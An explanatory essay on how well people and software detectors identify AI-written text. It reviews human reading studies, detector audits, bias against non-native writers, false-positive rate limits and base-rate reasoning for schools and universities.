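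People who do worse than chance may have the most to gain from feedback. In an experiment by Porter and Machery, people correctly identified whether a poem was written by a person or AI only 46.6% of the time. The writer Max Read points out in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that they must have been able to tell the poems apart to some extent but reversed the labels, like the judges who took GPT-4.5 for the human.

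Feedback didn't help the readers of online profiles in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, perhaps because they saw one profile at a time. Feedback on a pair shows readers a human text and a machine text on the same subject, which makes the differences easier to see. In the Czech study, people who used AI often did no better than others, with or without feedback. This may differ from the American result because the Czech researchers asked how often people used language models, while Russell and colleagues picked people who used them to write and then tested how well they could spot machine text.

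### Misplaced confidence

Average confidence was nearly the same in the two Czech groups, 4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without, but its relation to accuracy differed. In the group without feedback, each extra point of confidence went with 13% lower odds of being right. People in that group were least accurate when they chose 7, the highest rating, and were then right less than half the time. A school that asked teachers to report only cases they felt certain about could receive some of the least reliable accusations.

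In the feedback group, people who gave the top confidence rating did much better. Across the whole scale, though, the group's link between confidence and accuracy was weak enough that it could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that feedback removes the harmful kind of confidence, but weaker evidence that it makes confidence a useful guide to accuracy.

The American non-experts were overconfident in the same way: they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 but did about as well as chance. The experts were more realistic, and their average confidence fell from 4.39 in the first round to 4.21 when o1-pro's writing was introduced. In the last round, they gave 15% of their verdicts the lowest confidence rating.

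### Why everyday life doesn't correct the error

Milička and colleagues compare spotting machine text with swimming. People who can't swim usually know it, because they have tried or have watched others learn. Most people have never been properly tested on recognising machine text, so they have no basis for judging their own skill.

Teachers can't test how well they recognize chatbot writing by accusing students. A student who used a chatbot may deny it, and so will a student who didn't, so the teacher learns little from a denial. The innocent student can rarely prove that she wrote the essay. Occasionally a guilty student confesses, and the teacher remembers it as a success. But most false accusations go unrecognized among the denials, and the teacher learns nothing from essays that never aroused suspicion. A teacher could grow more confident for years without becoming more accurate.

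Suspicion also goes uncorrected in book reviews. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 reviews of three stars or fewer for Amazon bestsellers and used a language model to score how strongly each one alleged that a machine had written the book. Overall, 4.4% made the allegation. The figure was 35% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories, of which gardening had the highest rate.

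Some of these reviewers had evidence that others could check, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or chatbot replies left in the text. Others used "AI-generated" just to mean shallow or formulaic. Books about AI may well contain more machine text than books about gardening, as Dibia acknowledges. But a book on AI also makes a disappointed reader think of machine writing. The reviewer will probably never learn whether a machine wrote the book, and the accusation stays on the author's page for other buyers to read.

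### Other languages, and one text at a time

*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, first circulated in 2025 and published in July 2026) tested a larger group of skilled readers. The 19 participants judged nearly 9,000 examples in nine languages, drawn from 16 collections that included news, student essays, Wikipedia entries and tweets. All were native speakers who did research on language models or worked with them. They were right 87.6% of the time on average.

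That average covers accuracies from 100% on Russian news down to 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia entries and 50.1% on Arabic tweets, which is little better than guessing. In most of the tasks, the reader saw a human text and a machine text on the same subject and only had to say which was which. Teachers and editors seldom have such a pair to compare. Only the Arabic tweets and a set of Russian academic summaries, on which accuracy was 80%, were shown as single texts, and each of those tasks had just one reader. Still, three readers were right about 97% of pairs of Chinese student essays in which either essay, both or neither could be the machine's, so knowing that each pair contains one human and one machine text doesn't fully explain the high scores.

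The Arabic tweets also yield a false-positive rate, which the paired tasks mostly obscure. The reader attributed 48% of the human tweets in Egyptian dialect to a machine, but only 19% of those in Gulf dialect. The same reader also took 71% of the machine-written Gulf tweets for human, so the difference mostly reflects a stronger tendency to answer "human" for Gulf tweets rather than greater skill with that dialect. This is only one reader, but the result hints that a writer's chance of being recognized as human could depend on dialect.

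The 87.6% is partly due to untidy output. The machine texts often still had bullet points and the asterisks and hash signs that chatbots use for formatting, and some non-English ones contained stray words from other languages. Anyone passing off a text as their own would delete these. Milička and colleagues had removed the formatting and cut their texts to 100 words, which probably helps explain why their participants did so much worse.

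Among the less superficial differences, the human texts had more names, dates and figures, reflected local culture and religion, and varied more in length and mood. Wang and colleagues had their readers write new prompts to correct the machine's faults, then retested the readers on 13 of the collections. Average accuracy fell to 72.5%.

As a panel, the American experts held up better under similar treatment, but their individual false positives rose from 5 in 150 with plain o1-pro to 11 in 150 when o1-pro avoided their clues. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with readers finding fault with smaller things in human text once machine text loses its obvious signs.

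### Readers and newer models

The American and Czech experiments used machine texts from models released in 2024, and the multilingual study used models of about the same age. By late 2026, all of these models are well out of date. A word list learned from one model can mislead a reader about the next, as happened to Expert 2 with Claude. Newer models can also be harder to recognise. For example, the readers Zhao and colleagues tested did worse with GPT-5 than with GPT-4.

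Nobody seems to have repeated the expert experiment with the models of 2026. The closest follow-up is a December 2026 study by Desai and colleagues, including Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which tested 72 models as judges but no people. In 2025, GPT-4o with the experts' own guidebook caught 78% of the machine articles at best, and wrongly flagged 10.7% of the human ones. The newest models do far better, and one of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, costs $27 per thousand documents, compared with about $2,800 for a single human expert at the 2025 rate.

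Public quizzes give some idea of how well untrained readers do, although the players volunteer and may be keener than most. In May 2025, nearly 1,500 entries to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *The Lede Quiz* (2025) averaged 60% at telling the openings of real news stories from ChatGPT's versions. Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026), which uses human and machine-written reviews, had collected 7,066 scored responses by July 2026, averaging 9.71 out of 15, or 65%. These scores are a little above chance, but they combine two kinds of error, mistaking human writing for machine writing and the reverse.

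Tiredness could also matter, for example when a teacher has a pile of essays to read. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy on their news site fell after about 30 items. Machines wrote nearly all of those items, so accuracy could have fallen simply because tired readers answered "human" more often. If so, tired readers would mistake human writing for machine writing less often.

Averages may also hide a few very good readers. *Readers spot AI writing 64% of the time*, a company's blog post about its online test, reports that players got all ten answers right in 18 of 142 rounds. If everyone had been equally good, 64% accuracy would have produced only one or two perfect rounds. A skilled minority is the most likely explanation, unless some players saw the same texts twice.

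## Automated detectors, from the 2023 TOEFL essays to the 2026 audits

Developers can test a detector on thousands of texts of known origin, a test almost no teacher or editor applies to their own judgement. The results have varied widely. In 2023, seven detectors flagged, on average, more than half of a set of essays by English learners as machine-written. In 2026, two detectors flagged none of nearly 500 human passages. Better software explains part of the difference, but the researchers also used texts by very different kinds of writers.

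### How detectors work

Many early detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text's words are to a language model. A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. After "She boiled the kettle and made", for example, a model might give the words "a cup of tea" probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. The perplexity of a text is

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ]

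where N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word number i. For "a cup of tea" the result is 1.4, which means that the model was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.4 equally likely words. If the writer puts "gravy" instead of "tea", and the model gave "gravy" a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises to 7.3. A detector makes the same calculation over hundreds of words.

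Language models mostly generate probable words, so their prose tends to have low perplexity. A perplexity-based detector flags any text that scores below a cut-off. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies within a text.

People can write predictable, low-perplexity prose too. Schnell mentions people writing in a second language, who may rely on a narrower vocabulary and familiar constructions; people writing in technical fields, which have standard phrases; and careful writers, who remove their own odd word choices.

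A trained classifier learns from many texts labelled "human" or "machine", adjusting its internal weights until it predicts the labels well, so its developers don't have to decide in advance which features matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes Pangram as a classifier of this kind that doesn't use perplexity, and GPTZero as a detector that relies on perplexity and burstiness. Pangram's developers attribute its low false-positive rate to "hard-negative mining", in which they run the classifier on human writing, collect the texts it wrongly flags, and train it again with those texts included.

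A classifier will learn anything that separates the human texts from the machine texts in its training data, including accidental differences in how they were collected. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) showed this with 1,882 Russian documents. One classifier received only the name of each document's source, and none of the text. In the typical test it ranked every machine document as more likely to be machine-written than any human document, because no source contained both kinds. But when given human documents from a source that wasn't in its training data, it typically labelled all of them machine-written. A detector can therefore do very well on a benchmark and fail on writing from an unfamiliar source.

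*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that trained detectors, like perplexity-based ones, largely measure how typical a text is. If so, developers can't simply train away the bias against people who write typical prose, because the detector also uses typicality to catch machines. The argument explains why the bias arises, but it doesn't show how many people it affects. A good detector can still have very few false positives if typical human prose and machine prose overlap only a little.

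### The TOEFL essays

The best-known evidence of false positives comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven widely used detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese educational forum, all for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. For comparison, they ran the same detectors on 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14.

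The detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and about 5% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one. A school that ran all seven and acted on any flag would have accused almost all of the TOEFL writers.

A detector that flags 61.3% of human essays has a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.6, even if it flags every machine text. Its flag is no better as evidence than the suspicion of the German lecturers who judged thesis excerpts. The same detectors could have had a ratio of up to about 19 on the American essays, so the strength of a flag as evidence depended heavily on who wrote the essay.

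The TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the rest, which suggested that plain vocabulary was the cause. To test this, the researchers asked ChatGPT to improve the word choices in the TOEFL essays so that they sounded more like a native speaker's. Perplexity rose, and the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%.

Liang and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. When they had ChatGPT simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose from about 5% to about 57%. This is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have been responding to the machine's wording in the simplified essays. The first experiment doesn't have this problem, since machine involvement there made flags less common.

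Cheats could easily evade the same detectors. The researchers had ChatGPT write 31 college application essays. The best detection rate was 100% at first, but fell to 13% after ChatGPT revised the essays in "literary language". In 2023, a student who wrote simple English was therefore more likely to be flagged than one who asked a chatbot for literary English.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of writing in a second language, because the two groups of writers also differed in age, in their tasks and in how the researchers obtained their essays. A separate comparison avoids some of these differences by using 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by researchers in countries where English isn't the native language had lower perplexity, even after adjusting for the papers' review scores. However, the difference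 was only just statistically significant, and the comparison measured perplexity rather than how often detectors flagged the abstracts.

Liang and colleagues call their work a pilot study and warn that most of the seven detectors used GPT-2, a model from 2019, to calculate their scores. Their 61.3% false-positive rate describes the detectors of early 2023, but people still cite numbers like it as if they applied to detectors in general. A review of research on medical students, *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, reports median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments, and concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation. We can't assume that ratio applies to detectors outside those experiments without testing them.

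### Unequal errors in later detectors

ETS, which runs the TOEFL, has its own reasons to want a detector that is fair to second-language writers. Jiang, a research scientist there, and colleagues worked on detectors for essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. The detectors used perplexity and other features of the language, and told human essays from ChatGPT's with almost 100% accuracy. The researchers found no evidence that the detectors disadvantaged non-native writers.

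Schnell points out that this result doesn't contradict Liang's. Jiang's group built its detectors for one exam and tested them on essays from that exam, so the training data included plenty of non-native writing on the same sort of task. Liang's group tested general-purpose detectors on essays from elsewhere. A detector can evidently use perplexity and still work, provided that its developers have good examples of writing by the people it will be used to judge. A teacher who buys a general-purpose detector can't know whether its developers had such examples.

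Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, responded to Liang by testing its own detector. It reports no significant bias against English learners in documents that meet its minimum word count, and its analysis of longer documents covers those with at least 300 words. An independent study, *Who Writes What* (2025), found that writers' English proficiency and the kind of country they lived in consistently affected detectors' accuracy, while the effects of gender and academic field varied from one detector to another. Accuracy reflects both human writing that is wrongly flagged and machine writing that is missed, so those effects may not all be false accusations.

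Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, which appeared at a conference in July 2026. They applied sixteen publicly available detection systems to 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, of whom 10,664 were English learners. For each system, they estimated how much a student's gender, race, economic status and status as an English learner contributed to its errors.

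Most of the systems were more likely to flag English learners, but the effect was usually small. Of the 64 combinations of a system and a characteristic, only 12 showed a statistically significant effect that accounted for at least 5% of the variation the researchers could explain. Four of those 12 concerned English learners. Students from poorer households were often less likely than other students to be wrongly flagged, especially by two families of detectors.

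The systems with the largest gaps were mostly bad detectors. The table shows how much higher English learners scored on average and each system's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random machine text higher than a random human one (0.5 is no better than guessing).

| System | AUROC | Extra score for English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 0.99 | 0.001 |
| Glimpse | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.010 |
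| Ghostbuster | 0.67 | 0.143 |
| DeTeCtive (one version) | 0.48 | 0.180 |
| Zippy | 0.26 | 0.135 |

Six of the sixteen systems did worse than guessing. Across all sixteen, better detectors tended to show less bias, although the correlation was moderate (−0.49). That is encouraging for anyone using a good detector, but the study didn't include Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, which are the ones institutions are likely to pay for.

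There are two reasons to be careful with the results. Stowe and colleagues adjusted their estimates for perplexity. If learners get flagged because their prose is predictable, that adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. The scores in the table are raw averages, so they don't have this problem. They also report that seven systems were significantly more likely to flag non-White English learners, and that only one was significantly more likely to flag White English learners. But the first group had 9,443 essays and the second only 1,221, so the same gap would be much harder to detect in the second group. The study is better evidence that some systems treat learners unequally than that race is the reason.

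Stowe and colleagues also asked three expert annotators to judge 800 student texts, half of them machine-written. The annotators' accuracy ranged from 45% to 53%, and they showed no significant bias against any group, but three people are too few to settle whether human readers are fairer than detectors.

### Writing conditions

Some of the apparent difference between groups of writers may come from the conditions they write under. Someone who has to follow a template, answer a set question or meet an editor's rules has less freedom to choose words that a language model wouldn't predict. Kirichenko offers this as a hypothesis in the Russian study. It seems plausible for the TOEFL essays, because candidates often practise set structures, but we can't tell from Liang's data how much of the 61.3% came from the test and how much from the writers' English.

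Kirichenko's main experiment varied the instructions while keeping the author the same. Four language models each wrote articles on 45 tasks, with a neutral brief, a strict editorial brief, or instructions to avoid typical features of machine prose. Four procedures then scored how machine-like each article was: a style index, a trained classifier, a measure closely related to perplexity, and a chatbot acting as judge.

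The wording of the brief changed the scores, but the direction varied by procedure. When the models were told to avoid machine-like features, three procedures gave lower scores and the chatbot judge gave higher ones. The strict brief raised scores on the style index and the classifier, which use the same features, but the evidence from the other two procedures was too weak to support a conclusion. Machines wrote all of these articles, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much a strict brief would affect a person.

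The classifier's false-positive rates on the study's human texts, all from before 2022, fit the hypothesis but can't confirm it. The median rate was 3.8% overall, 6.6% for academic papers and 1.3% for news. Every formal text in the collection was an academic paper, so the higher rate could come from the formality, the subject matter or something about the journals.

In one of Kirichenko's tests, removing the bold type from a machine-written article lowered the classifier's estimated probability that a machine had written it from at least 97% to at most 23%. The text was unchanged, but the software that prepared it for the classifier no longer recognised some lines as headings.

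### Lightly polished text

Detectors that classify purely human text almost perfectly may still flag it after a chatbot has tidied it, as Karr and colleagues found with research abstracts. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a similar experiment on letters to medical journals. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human, but flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT had polished them. Only 15% to 25% of the polished letters received a high-confidence flag, so a journal that ignored weaker flags would have made far fewer accusations.

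The most dramatic figures come from a study of Arabic articles. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025) collected 400 human articles from 2020 or earlier and asked ten language models to polish each one by 10%, 25%, 50% or 75%. They then ran 100 of the articles through the commercial detector Originality.ai, which flagged 8% of the originals but 88% of the versions that Mistral or Gemma-3 had been asked to polish by 10%.

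The models often changed much more than the researchers asked. Almohaimeed and colleagues measured how much vocabulary each polished article shared with its original, dividing the number of distinct words found in both texts by the total number of distinct words across the two. Replacing one word in ten gives an overlap of about 82%.

| Model asked to polish by 10% | Overlap with the original | Flagged by Originality.ai |
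|---|---|---|
| No polishing | 100% | 8% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 89% | 10% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 70% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 77% |
| Mistral | 65% | 88% |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 61% | 24% |
| Gemma-3 | 45% | 88% |

Of the models in the table, only Claude kept its changes within the limit, and its edits hardly increased the number of flags. Mistral's overlap of 65% implies that it replaced roughly a fifth of the words, and Gemma-3 replaced more than a third. The 88% is therefore evidence about moderate rewriting, not about correcting a few mistakes.

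The amount of rewriting doesn't fully explain the difference in flags, because LLaMA-3 rewrote more than Mistral did but triggered far fewer. Originality.ai may have been better at recognising the style of some models than others. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* found a similar difference in English, where GPTZero gave human abstracts an average score of 56% when a Gemini model had improved them and 20% when ChatGPT o1 had. Two students who break no rules and ask for the same help could get different verdicts because they use different chatbots.

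Some of these flags are accurate. *A Berkeley professor wrote about students cutting corners* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a detector marked a mathematics professor's op-ed as partly AI-assisted. The professor says she used AI only to edit, which is consistent with the flag.

### The audits of 2025 and 2026

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), the economists Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and one free one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. The passages came from old novels, news articles, blogs, résumés, restaurant reviews, and Amazon product reviews. For each passage, four language models wrote a counterpart of similar length and content.

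Epoch AI's audit used the detectors available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Three recent models wrote the machine texts. They wrote some from only a short prompt, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. For the rest, they read five passages by one of the 99 writers and wrote something new in the same style.

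| Detector | Jabarian and Imas: human text flagged | Epoch AI: human text flagged | Epoch AI: style imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 4% | 18% |
| RoBERTa (free) | 95% | not tested | not tested |

The first column uses a cut-off of 0.5 on each detector's scale from 0 to 1. A different cut-off might suit RoBERTa better, so Jabarian and Imas also picked the cut-off for each detector and genre that best separated human from machine text. RoBERTa still flagged 31% to 78% of the human-written texts, depending on the genre. The rate was lowest for Amazon reviews and highest for news, where RoBERTa usually gave the human article a higher machine score than the machine-written version.

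The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a short summary of the research, attributes the 78% to "open source options", but the study tested only one free detector, which its developers had trained on GPT-2 text. Its failure shows that people shouldn't use an old detector on new text, but not that all free detectors are bad. Desklib, which is publicly available, did very well on the student essays in Stowe's study.

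Originality.ai did much worse in Epoch AI's audit than in the earlier one, and 16 of its 19 false positives were in fiction. It flagged about 10% of the fiction passages. In the earlier audit, with a cut-off tuned for novels, it had flagged 0.25% of the novel excerpts. The audits used different versions of the detector and different cut-offs, and the novels were all from before 2000, while the stories were more recent. Whatever the reason for the gap, a magazine editor couldn't have predicted the later rate from the earlier one.

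All three commercial detectors caught nearly everything the models wrote from a short prompt, but they missed between 24% and 29% of the imitations of scientific prose. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It had no false positives on scientific prose, so it seems to classify text as human when human and machine styles are similar. That protects honest scientists, but it also lets some people who give a model five samples of their work go undetected.

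### Choosing a cap on false positives

A detector's false-positive rate depends on its cut-off. In the first audit, Originality.ai flagged very few human texts with a cut-off of 0.5, but it missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. With the tuned cut-offs, it missed at most about 4% in any genre, but its false-positive rate rose to around 2% for short reviews. A university could not use either pair of numbers alone to compare Originality.ai with a rival.

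Jabarian and Imas propose comparing detectors on equal terms by using what they call a policy cap. An institution first decides the highest false-positive rate it will accept, perhaps 0.5%. It then runs each detector on human texts and adjusts the cut-off until the detector flags no more than that share. Finally, it compares how much machine text each detector still catches. A university might choose a low cap because a false accusation does so much harm, while a website removing fake reviews might accept a higher one.

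When false positives were capped at 0.5%, only Pangram met the limit without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. The other two commercial detectors did much better at a cap of 1%, and RoBERTa missed most machine text at any cap. Even at a cap of 0.01%, Pangram missed only about 1% of the text from most models. But 0.01% of the 1,992 human passages is a fifth of one passage, so a detector could meet that cap only by flagging none of them. A sample of that size can't show that a detector's false positive rate is as low as one in 10,000.

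A cap also holds only for writing similar to the samples used to set it. If a university sets its cut-off using newspaper articles and then judges lab reports, the rate may exceed 0.5%.

### Is the rate really one in 10,000?

Pangram's false-positive rate is 0.01%, or one in 10,000, according to a company spokesperson cited in Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages*. None of the independent tests covered here is large enough to confirm that rate.

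If a detector flags a proportion p of all human texts, the probability that it flags none of n human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. That probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would produce at least one false positive more than 95% of the time. So after a test with no false positives, 3/n is a reasonable upper limit for the rate.

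| Test | Human texts | Upper limit if none is flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Pangram and GPTZero | 495 | 0.6%, or 1 in 165 |
| Jabarian and Imas, Pangram | 1,992 | 0.15%, or 1 in 660 |
| Op-eds cited in the dispute over opinion writing | 4,344 | 0.07%, or 1 in 1,450 |
| Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 | 9,687 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,200 |

Confirming a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 human texts with no errors. The tests are consistent with Pangram's claim, but also with a rate several times higher. According to Kharisma (2026), in *Pangram 4 review*, the company now claims a lower rate of 0.0041%, or about one in 24,000, for Pangram 4, released in July 2026. That figure is for long English documents in complete sentences. To confirm it, an outsider would need more than 70,000 such documents, all written by humans and none flagged.

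The calculation assumes that the texts are independent, but Epoch AI took five passages from each author. If a detector tends to flag all of a person's writing or none of it, the effective sample size is closer to 99 (the number of authors) than to 495 (the number of passages), and the upper limit is about 3%. The same problem affects any collection with many articles by the same columnists.

A low error rate can also come from a small sample. Pangram's *Is AI Writing the News?* (2025) cites a false-positive rate of 0.08% for news, from the audit by Jabarian and Imas. That audit contained only 300 human news articles, so a single mistake would be a rate of 0.33%. The 0.08% equals one in 1,200, so it presumably comes from comparing the same 300 articles with the output of each of the four models and averaging. Even no mistakes on 300 articles would leave an upper limit of 1% on the true rate.

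How much this uncertainty matters depends on how the detector is used. Semafor ran 310 guest op-eds from three publications through Pangram, which labelled ten of them at least 80% AI. If all 310 were written by humans, a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would give an average of 0.03 false positives, and a rate of 0.6% would give about two. At either rate, it is very unlikely that all ten labels were mistakes. But the difference between the rates would matter a great deal to the writer of any one of those op-eds, and to a university that checks many thousands of essays a year.

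### Writers and genres with little testing

The two recent audits mostly used writing by published authors, journalists and reviewers. Neither included student essays or reported results by the writers' first language. Stowe and colleagues tested detectors on thousands of essays by English learners, but did not include the leading commercial ones. So there is still little independent evidence on the question that made Liang's study famous, which is whether the detectors schools now buy wrongly flag essays by students writing in a second language.

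African writers of English have raised a similar complaint. *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud* (Whitcomb, 2026) discusses an article in the *Pan African Review* by Timi Olagunju, who argued that detectors are biased against African writers because their schooling encouraged careful, correct English. The blogger Cremieux tested this on 150 articles from the same publication, all from before 2024, and Pangram flagged none of them. That is good evidence against a large bias, but a sample of 150 can't rule out a false positive rate of up to 2%. Cremieux also considered that Pangram may have been trained on some of these articles as examples of human writing, which would have made the test too easy. The same problem could also affect the audits, which used well-known authors and public collections of text.

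Researchers have begun to gather writing for broader tests of detectors. The benchmark *BAID* (2025) covers African American and Singaporean English, writing by teenage bloggers and students with disabilities, and sentences in youth slang, among others. These kinds of writing differ from the standard in opposite directions, so a detector could flag some more often and others less often.

Short texts are harder to judge because they contain less evidence. Jabarian and Imas tested 160 human passages of fewer than 50 words. Pangram's false-positive rate reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews, and GPTZero's reached 3.3%. Originality.ai did not score some passages because they were too short, which is probably the safest response. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) also warns that performance drops sharply on short answers.

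Most detectors also struggle with essays that a person and a model wrote together, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer finds it suspicious that so many of Pangram's results are 100% AI or 100% human, since people probably mix much of the machine text they publish with their own words. He calls this evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't show how often Pangram misjudges mixed text.

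Detectors have been tested much less in languages other than English, and some of those sold for other languages are very poor. On Almohaimeed's original Arabic articles, Originality.ai had the lowest false-positive rate of four commercial detectors, at 8%. ZeroGPT flagged 38% of the human articles, Isgen 57% and Smodin 80%. General-purpose chatbots did little better when used as detectors. Claude-4 Sonnet caught 83% of the machine articles but also flagged 16% of the human ones. GPT-4o flagged fewer than 1% of the human articles because it labeled nearly everything human, including 84% of the machine articles.

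## Detectors in schools and universities: the effect of base rates

The likelihood that a flagged essay is machine-written depends on the base rate (the share of all essays that are machine-written) as well as the detector's false-positive rate, so a teacher who knew the false-positive rate exactly still couldn't work out that likelihood from it alone.

Call the base rate π, the true-positive rate T and the false-positive rate F. Out of all the essays handed in, a share πT are machine-written and flagged, and a share (1 − π)F are human-written and flagged. The positive predictive value is the first group divided by both groups together:

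positive predictive value = πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a flagged essay is machine-written. Suppose a university receives 10,000 essays and its detector catches 95% of the machine-written ones. If 1% of the essays are machine-written, there are 100 of them and the detector flags 95. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 99 of the 9,900 human essays. So 95 of the 194 flagged essays, or 49%, are machine-written.

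| Base rate | Machine essays flagged | Human essays flagged (F = 1%) | Chance a flag is right (F = 1%) | Human essays flagged (F = 0.01%) | Chance a flag is right (F = 0.01%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% | about 1 | 99% |
| 5% | 475 | 95 | 83% | about 1 | 99.8% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 50 | 99% | 0 or 1 | 99.99% |

Schnell repeats the calculation for a worse detector, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Its flags are correct 16% of the time at a base rate of 1%, and 95% of the time at a base rate of 50%.

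The theorem is easier to use with odds. After a flag, the odds that an essay is machine-written are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, T/F. For the detector with a 1% false-positive rate, the ratio is 95, so odds of 1 to 99 become 95 to 99. For the detector with a 0.01% rate, the ratio is 9,500, which is large enough to outweigh almost any plausible base rate. The familiar warning about base rates therefore applies fully to the first detector but hardly at all to the second. However, nobody has confirmed the 0.01% rate on student essays.

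Many misconduct panels decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning they find against a student if guilt is more likely than not. In the first row of the table, a flag from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate falls just short of that standard. In the second row it meets the standard easily, although one in six flagged students is innocent. The rows differ in how much other students cheat, which the panel probably doesn't know.

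### Vanderbilt's 750 papers

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee used a kind of base-rate reasoning when it switched off Turnitin's AI detector. It had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022, according to its *Guidance on AI Detection and Why We’re Disabling Turnitin’s AI Detector* (2023). At the 1% false-positive rate that Turnitin then claimed, the detector could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

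That is a count of false flags, and it is little help in judging how far to trust any one flag. If 1% of the papers had been machine-written, about half of all flags would have been false. If half of the papers had been, only about 375 of some 36,000 flags would have been false, so nearly every flag would have been right. A university deciding whether to buy a detector should care about the count, because each false flag means a wrongly accused student, however many cheats the detector also catches. A panel judging one flagged essay needs to know the proportion of flags that are false.

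Vanderbilt had other reasons too. Turnitin had switched the feature on with less than a day's notice and no way to turn it off, and wouldn't explain what patterns its software looked for. Vanderbilt also worried about bias against non-native writers, and about giving students' work to other companies if it used their detectors.

### How the base rate changes from term to term

Reagle's *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It* gives rare data on the base rate in a single course, Communication in the Digital Age. Reagle, who teaches the course, ran Pangram on a sample of the short reading responses that students had posted on wiki pages since 2019. Pangram flagged none of the 278 responses from before or during the term in which ChatGPT appeared. By the calculation used for the detector audits, that puts the false-positive rate on this kind of writing below about 1%.

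The last column below takes the pessimistic view that the rate really is 1%, and assumes that Pangram catches 95% of machine text.

| Term | Responses sampled | Flagged as AI or mixed | Chance a flag is right if F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | 50 | 6% | 84% |
| Fall 2023 | 50 | 6% | 84% |
| Spring 2024 | 50 | 26% | 97% |
| Spring 2025 | 50 | 18% | 95% |
| Fall 2025 | 50 | 42% | 99% |
| Spring 2026 | 50 | 6% | 84% |

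These shares are rough because each sample has 50 responses. The 6% is three responses, and the true figure could easily have been 2% or 15%. But the rise to 42% and the fall after it are both too big to be chance.

In spring 2026, Reagle told students that Pangram would check every response, required links to version histories, gave zeros for machine-written work and referred students who lied about it to the conduct office. Pangram then flagged only a few responses, either because fewer students used AI or because more of them learned to hide it. Reagle doesn't know which. Either way, a flag that spring was weaker evidence of AI use than a flag the previous fall, because honest responses could have made up a larger share of those flagged.

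Base rates can differ between groups of students as well as between terms. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* examined applications to an American master's programme that forbids AI help. In 2025, GPTZero flagged at least one essay as primarily AI-generated for 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones. The researchers found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often, which is some reassurance after the TOEFL study. But an admissions officer who applied Bayes' theorem to each group separately would suspect an honest international applicant more than an honest domestic one on the same evidence, because other international applicants appear to have used AI more often.

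A high base rate of AI use doesn't imply a high base rate of cheating. InDaily's *More than half of university assignments use AI. How should unis respond?* (2026) points out that a high score may reflect help that the student disclosed. Suppose half of all essays contain AI text and the rules allow it in four out of five of those. Even if 99% of flagged essays contained AI text, only about 20% of them might involve misconduct.

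### The risk to one student

A student might hand in 40 essays over a degree. If each essay has a 1% chance of a false flag and the errors are independent, an honest student has a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of being falsely flagged at least once. If the chance per essay were 0.01%, the chance over the degree would be 0.4%.

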